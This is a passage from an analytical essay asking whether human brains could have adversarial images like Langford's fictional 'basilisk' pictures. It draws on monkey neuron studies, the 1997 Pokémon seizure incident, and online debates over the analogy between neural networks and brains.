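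One result from the same study counts against a portable basilisk. The team used its model to look for a single faint perturbation that would work when added to any photograph, but the model predicted no net effect. Each photograph needed its own perturbation. Langford's Parrot works on any wall, although it is a bold, standalone picture rather than a faint addition to another one.

All these experiments changed how fast chosen cells fired while the monkey was looking, but none showed harm or a lasting change. One cell that Ponce and colleagues studied was still responding to pictures two days after an experiment. The 2025 study did not test whether the monkeys noticed anything or behaved differently. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* extends the approach to people, using pictures designed to produce a chosen pattern of activity across brain regions.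 Bashivan hopes such methods might one day help treat depression, according to Medical Xpress (2019), but that would first require a good model of the cells involved in emotion.

### Flashing lights

Roughly one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights, or less often bold stripes, can set off a seizure. On 16 December 1997, an episode of *Pokémon* on Japanese television filled the screen with red and blue light that alternated about 12 times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took about 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children. Nobody died, but some had seizures, including many who had never had one before, and others had headaches, nausea or blurred vision.

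Langford's Trembler is the closest match in the stories, especially given Harry's borderline epilepsy. But the *Pokémon* sequence harmed people through its rhythm and colour. Strong flashes make large numbers of cells in the visual cortex fire together, and in a susceptible brain that activity can spread into a seizure. The picture's content and fine detail hardly matter, whereas turning an adversarial perturbation upside down can remove its effect. Most of the millions of people who watched the episode were unharmed, while the Parrot kills almost anyone who sees it. Broadcasters can also check for the trigger automatically using simple rules, such as a maximum of three flashes a second, but nobody has found a comparably simple rule for spotting adversarial images.

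## The argument that brains must have adversarial images too

Crafted images have nudged people's choices and driven cells in monkeys' brains, but nobody has found a picture that harms people as the Parrot does. Some writers, very few of whom mention Langford, think powerful images of this sort probably exist anyway, because a brain is a neural network too.

### Who makes the comparison

The plainest link between the stories and the research is *Towards computing a BLIT*, a page on the website of brmlab, a hackerspace in Prague. Its anonymous author starts from adversarial examples and asks whether images could cause "surprising effects in biological neural networks". The author uses Langford's term without naming him, and lists hints rather than making an argument. Optical illusions and camouflage already make brains misread what they see. Specially designed pictures activated chosen brain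 cells in macaques. Trypophobia, an aversion to clusters of small holes or bumps, may be an evolved reaction. None of these is close to lethal, and the author's nearest real example is video that occasionally triggers epileptic seizures.

In February 2022, someone posted the basilisk FAQ on the link-sharing site MetaFilter. In the thread, *Bitrot that doesn't kill posts makes them stronger* (2022), the commenter Kadin2048 connected the Parrot with sunglasses that defeat face detection and stickers that defeat number-plate readers. Kadin2048 doubted that any picture would melt people's brains, but expected a long contest between "Basilisk and anti-Basilisk software" aimed at cameras. A camera facing a public street feeds its images into complicated software, so a picture might exploit a bug and let an intruder in. Another commenter, kaibutsu, found this too pessimistic because many models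 share the code that runs neural networks and developers test it heavily, so it is often safer than the hand-written code it replaces.

A third commenter, tavella, could believe in deadly patterns deep inside a mathematical set but not in deadly stencils. The mixed results of printed patches give that objection some support. Stross didn't mention machine vision, but he pointed out that the vampires in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* suffer when they see right angles, which he counts as a version of Langford's idea.

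Other people compare brains with fooled machines without mentioning Langford. An older MetaFilter thread, *No This Isn't About Knitting* (2017), is about a 3D-printed turtle that a Google network classified as a gun. One commenter said that brains have the same problem and gave the example of pareidolia, the tendency to see faces or figures that aren't there. Another repeated a remark that optical illusions are really failures of the brain.

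Gwern Branwen's *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory* lists experiments on vision alongside studies of magic tricks, illusions in speech and human decision-making, and a 2026 piece on how addictive it is to play against a particular chess program. It also includes "Sort By Controversial" (2018), a story about software that writes statements designed to set people against each other, but nothing by Langford. *April 16, 2026* (2023), by the AI researcher Josh Achiam, uses invented news pages to tell a story in which perturbed pixels make a person hallucinate an idea. Achiam credits a neuroscience paper and the writer qntm.

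In the short talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein treats the matter as a practical danger. He describes losing two hours to Twitter, which he calls a stupid algorithm that rearranges existing posts. He thinks he would be helpless against a system that generated video, audio and text tailored to his brain. Adversarial examples are his "motivating example" of such precise control over a neural system.

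He also repeated the omelette experiment on his audience. He estimated that about 50 per cent more hands went up for the copy perturbed towards "cat". That is a split of roughly 60 to 40, far more lopsided than in the controlled version, but the audience could see one another's hands. He doesn't mention Langford either.

### The argument in full

These writers rarely spell out the whole argument. It has five steps:

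1. Artificial neural networks have adversarial images.
2. A brain is a neural network of the relevant kind.
3. So brains have adversarial images too.
4. Some of those images would have severe effects.
5. Somebody could find them.

Nobody disputes that artificial networks have adversarial images. But the argument starts from misreadings, so the severe effects have to come from somewhere else.

### Whether a brain is the relevant kind of network

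The best evidence that artificial networks resemble brains comes from the monkey experiments, in which pictures designed on artificial networks worked on real cells. Direct attacks on cells in the primate visual system also suggest that they are about as sensitive to crafted changes as adversarially trained networks. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) adds that both spread information over many units. No single unit in the network stands for "white flower", just as no single cell in the brain stands for somebody's grandmother. Shalizi calls the networks a "caricature" of animal nervous systems, which seems about right.

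The usual objection is that brains do much more than a classifier does. People move their eyes, and later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Experimenters flash pictures for a fraction of a second partly to limit this feedback.

Similar structure also isn't enough to show that brains must have adversarial images. Adversarial training can make a network much harder to fool without changing its design. Brains would have to share whatever causes the weakness, and researchers disagree about the cause. If networks fail because they add up thousands of tiny changes, brains might share the weakness, since brain cells also add up inputs. If networks fail because they rely on patterns that people can't perceive, those patterns should have little effect on people, though people may have blind spots that no network shares.

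Brains do have adversarial images in a weak sense. Illusions and camouflage are patterns that make a brain misinterpret what it sees, and some of them are deliberate. The dispute is about how strong the effects could get.

### Bandwidth and advertising

In one online debate about whether patterns of light could take a person over, a proponent argued that they could because people take in far more information than they put out. By a rough estimate, the eyes send the brain about 8 million bits a second, while a person's deliberate speech and actions amount to about 10. In a minute, an attacker could therefore deliver 480 million bits to somebody who produces about 600. Since everything a person sees changes the physical state of the brain, the proponent reasoned, some possible sequence of images should push the neurons into a new pattern of behaviour and keep them there. Langford's idea came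 up in the debate only in a joke about Berryman's technique.

But 8 million bits a second is only an upper limit on an attacker's control, which could be far lower. A classifier with 1,000 labels takes in 150,528 numbers of 8 bits each, about 1.2 million bits, but its choice of label carries only about 10 bits. An attacker who controls every pixel can control only that choice. A brain has many more possible responses, and what it sees can change it permanently, so it might be more exposed than a classifier, though the bandwidth figure can't show by how much.

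The proponent argued that advertisers can reliably influence people, so brains are at least that easy to steer, and a more powerful optimiser might go much further. The proponent also cited cults and hypnosis. A sceptic replied that an advertisement affects people much as seeing its contents in real life would. Cult leaders can watch how a recruit responds, adjust what they do, and control most of what the recruit sees and hears for a long time. Hypnosis depends on a willing subject who understands the instructions, and it wears off.

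This reply works well against a stencil on a wall but less well against the system Sohl-Dickstein fears, which could also adjust to its viewer. However, such a system would be more like a cult leader than like the Parrot.

### Why a strong effect might not spread

The sceptic also argued that sight affects behaviour only through the judgement that something "looks like X". People run from a tiger because it looks like a tiger, so an attacker who wants them to run has to make them see a tiger or something equally frightening. The proponent answered that light makes neurons fire, which can have all sorts of effects. Photosensitive epilepsy is at least one case where the proponent is right, because the seizure doesn't depend on what the flashes look like.

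Another objection was that no striking human case is known. The sceptic said that people would recognise one, because a computer can measure how similar two pictures are without relying on human eyes. The sceptic added that all the easily confused pictures they had seen were measurably similar. The "wormhole" images are a problem for this claim, because small changes to the pixels made people see a different animal. Also, nobody has searched for human cases with anything like the tools available for networks.

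The sceptic expected any such image to depend on the person, the viewing angle and perhaps the viewer's mood. An attacker could tailor the image to one viewer, as Sohl-Dickstein imagines, but unlike Langford's Parrot, it would not kill whoever walked past.

The proponent had observed that adversarial images which work on many different AI systems tend to look more reasonable to people. The sceptic used this as an objection, arguing that if one image works on minds with very different wiring, the cause must be something all competent viewers share, such as knowing what a dog looks like, rather than a quirk of the wiring. Zhou and Firestone found that people could guess some of the labels machines had given to fooling images, which is compatible with this argument.

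This is a serious problem for a portable basilisk. An image that exploits the quirks of one brain will probably fail on the next passer-by, and one that works on everybody will probably resemble whatever it makes them see. The proponent conceded that the case for strong effects rested largely on hunches. But the objection is incomplete, because human brains share much of their wiring. Motion illusions, for example, work on most people.

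### From sight to values

Some people who work on AI safety apply the same reasoning to values and judgement, again without mentioning Langford. They suggest that people may behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly everywhere around it. This is a much bolder claim than saying that people have occasional flaws.

Critics answer that people can use slow thinking and quick reactions to check each other. People have also used explicit reasoning successfully in situations far from those in which humans evolved. Defenders of the claim reply that the two can fail together, for example when people reason their way to a conclusion they already wanted. They add that some arguments may be extremely persuasive and still wrong, which would make them adversarial inputs for slow thinking. Other researchers accept that some inputs make people behave badly, but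 question how much the analogy adds beyond that, since the remedies for people and for networks look so different.

In Langford's stories, Berryman turns his fatal thought into a picture to get past the kind of defence that these critics are relying on.

### Misleading a mind and taking it over

Another participant in the online debate borrowed a distinction from computer security between data, which a system works on, and control, the instructions that determine what the system does. Engineers try to keep the two separate. If a visitor to a website types a false name into a form, the database stores it as it would any other name. But if the visitor types a database command and a badly written program runs it, the visitor has taken control of the database.

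A misleading advertisement is like the false name. The viewer's brain interprets it in the usual way and for the viewer's own purposes, but the viewer may end up buying the wrong drink. A basilisk would be like the command, because the image would determine what the brain does instead of being something the brain interprets. The participant pointed out that even cult members still act like human beings with unusual priorities.

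By this test, an ordinary adversarial image is like the advertisement, because a network that labels a bus "ostrich" is doing its normal calculations with its normal weights. So even if brains have close equivalents of these images, they would mislead people without taking them over. Pictures have taken over computers, but by the route that worried Kadin2048. Attackers have broken into phones with image files that exploited bugs in the software that decodes them. This software was not a neural network, so the break-ins are poor evidence about brains.

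The proponent answered that in a brain some data always leaks into control. That seems right, because the connections between brain cells both store what a person has learned and do the processing. The MetaFilter thread about the FAQ links to a harmless example, the McCollough effect, in which looking at coloured stripes makes people see faint colours on black-and-white stripes, sometimes for up to three months. A still picture can therefore change how the visual system works, though the change is slight and very specific. Photosensitive seizures are far more disruptive, but nobody can use them to choose what the victim does.

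The sceptic objected that there are many more possible courses of action than possible pictures, so an attacker couldn't expect to find a picture for every purpose. This counts against mind control but hardly applies to Langford's basilisks. The Parrot, for example, only has to make a brain stop.

### Whether anyone could find one

Nobody has a complete simulation of a person's brain, so an attacker would probably have to search by trial and error. That works only if the attacker can see partial success, as was possible with the monkeys. If a picture had no effect until it killed someone, the attacker couldn't tell which changes brought it closer to working.

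Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to produce markings that disable any predator that looks at them. Such markings would give an animal an enormous advantage, yet the known results are camouflage, false eyes, warning colours and perhaps the zebra's stripes. This is evidence that basilisks are not easy to find, though it isn't conclusive. Evolution favours changes that help at each step, so it would probably not produce a pattern that worked only when complete, and few animals have been under much pressure to evolve patterns that affect human brains in particular.

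MacLeod's heroine is impatient with the Langford hack, but she would have less reason to be impatient with the manipulation that Sohl-Dickstein fears. Companies can already measure small gains in attention or sales across huge audiences, so they could build on many partial successes when searching for more persuasive material.
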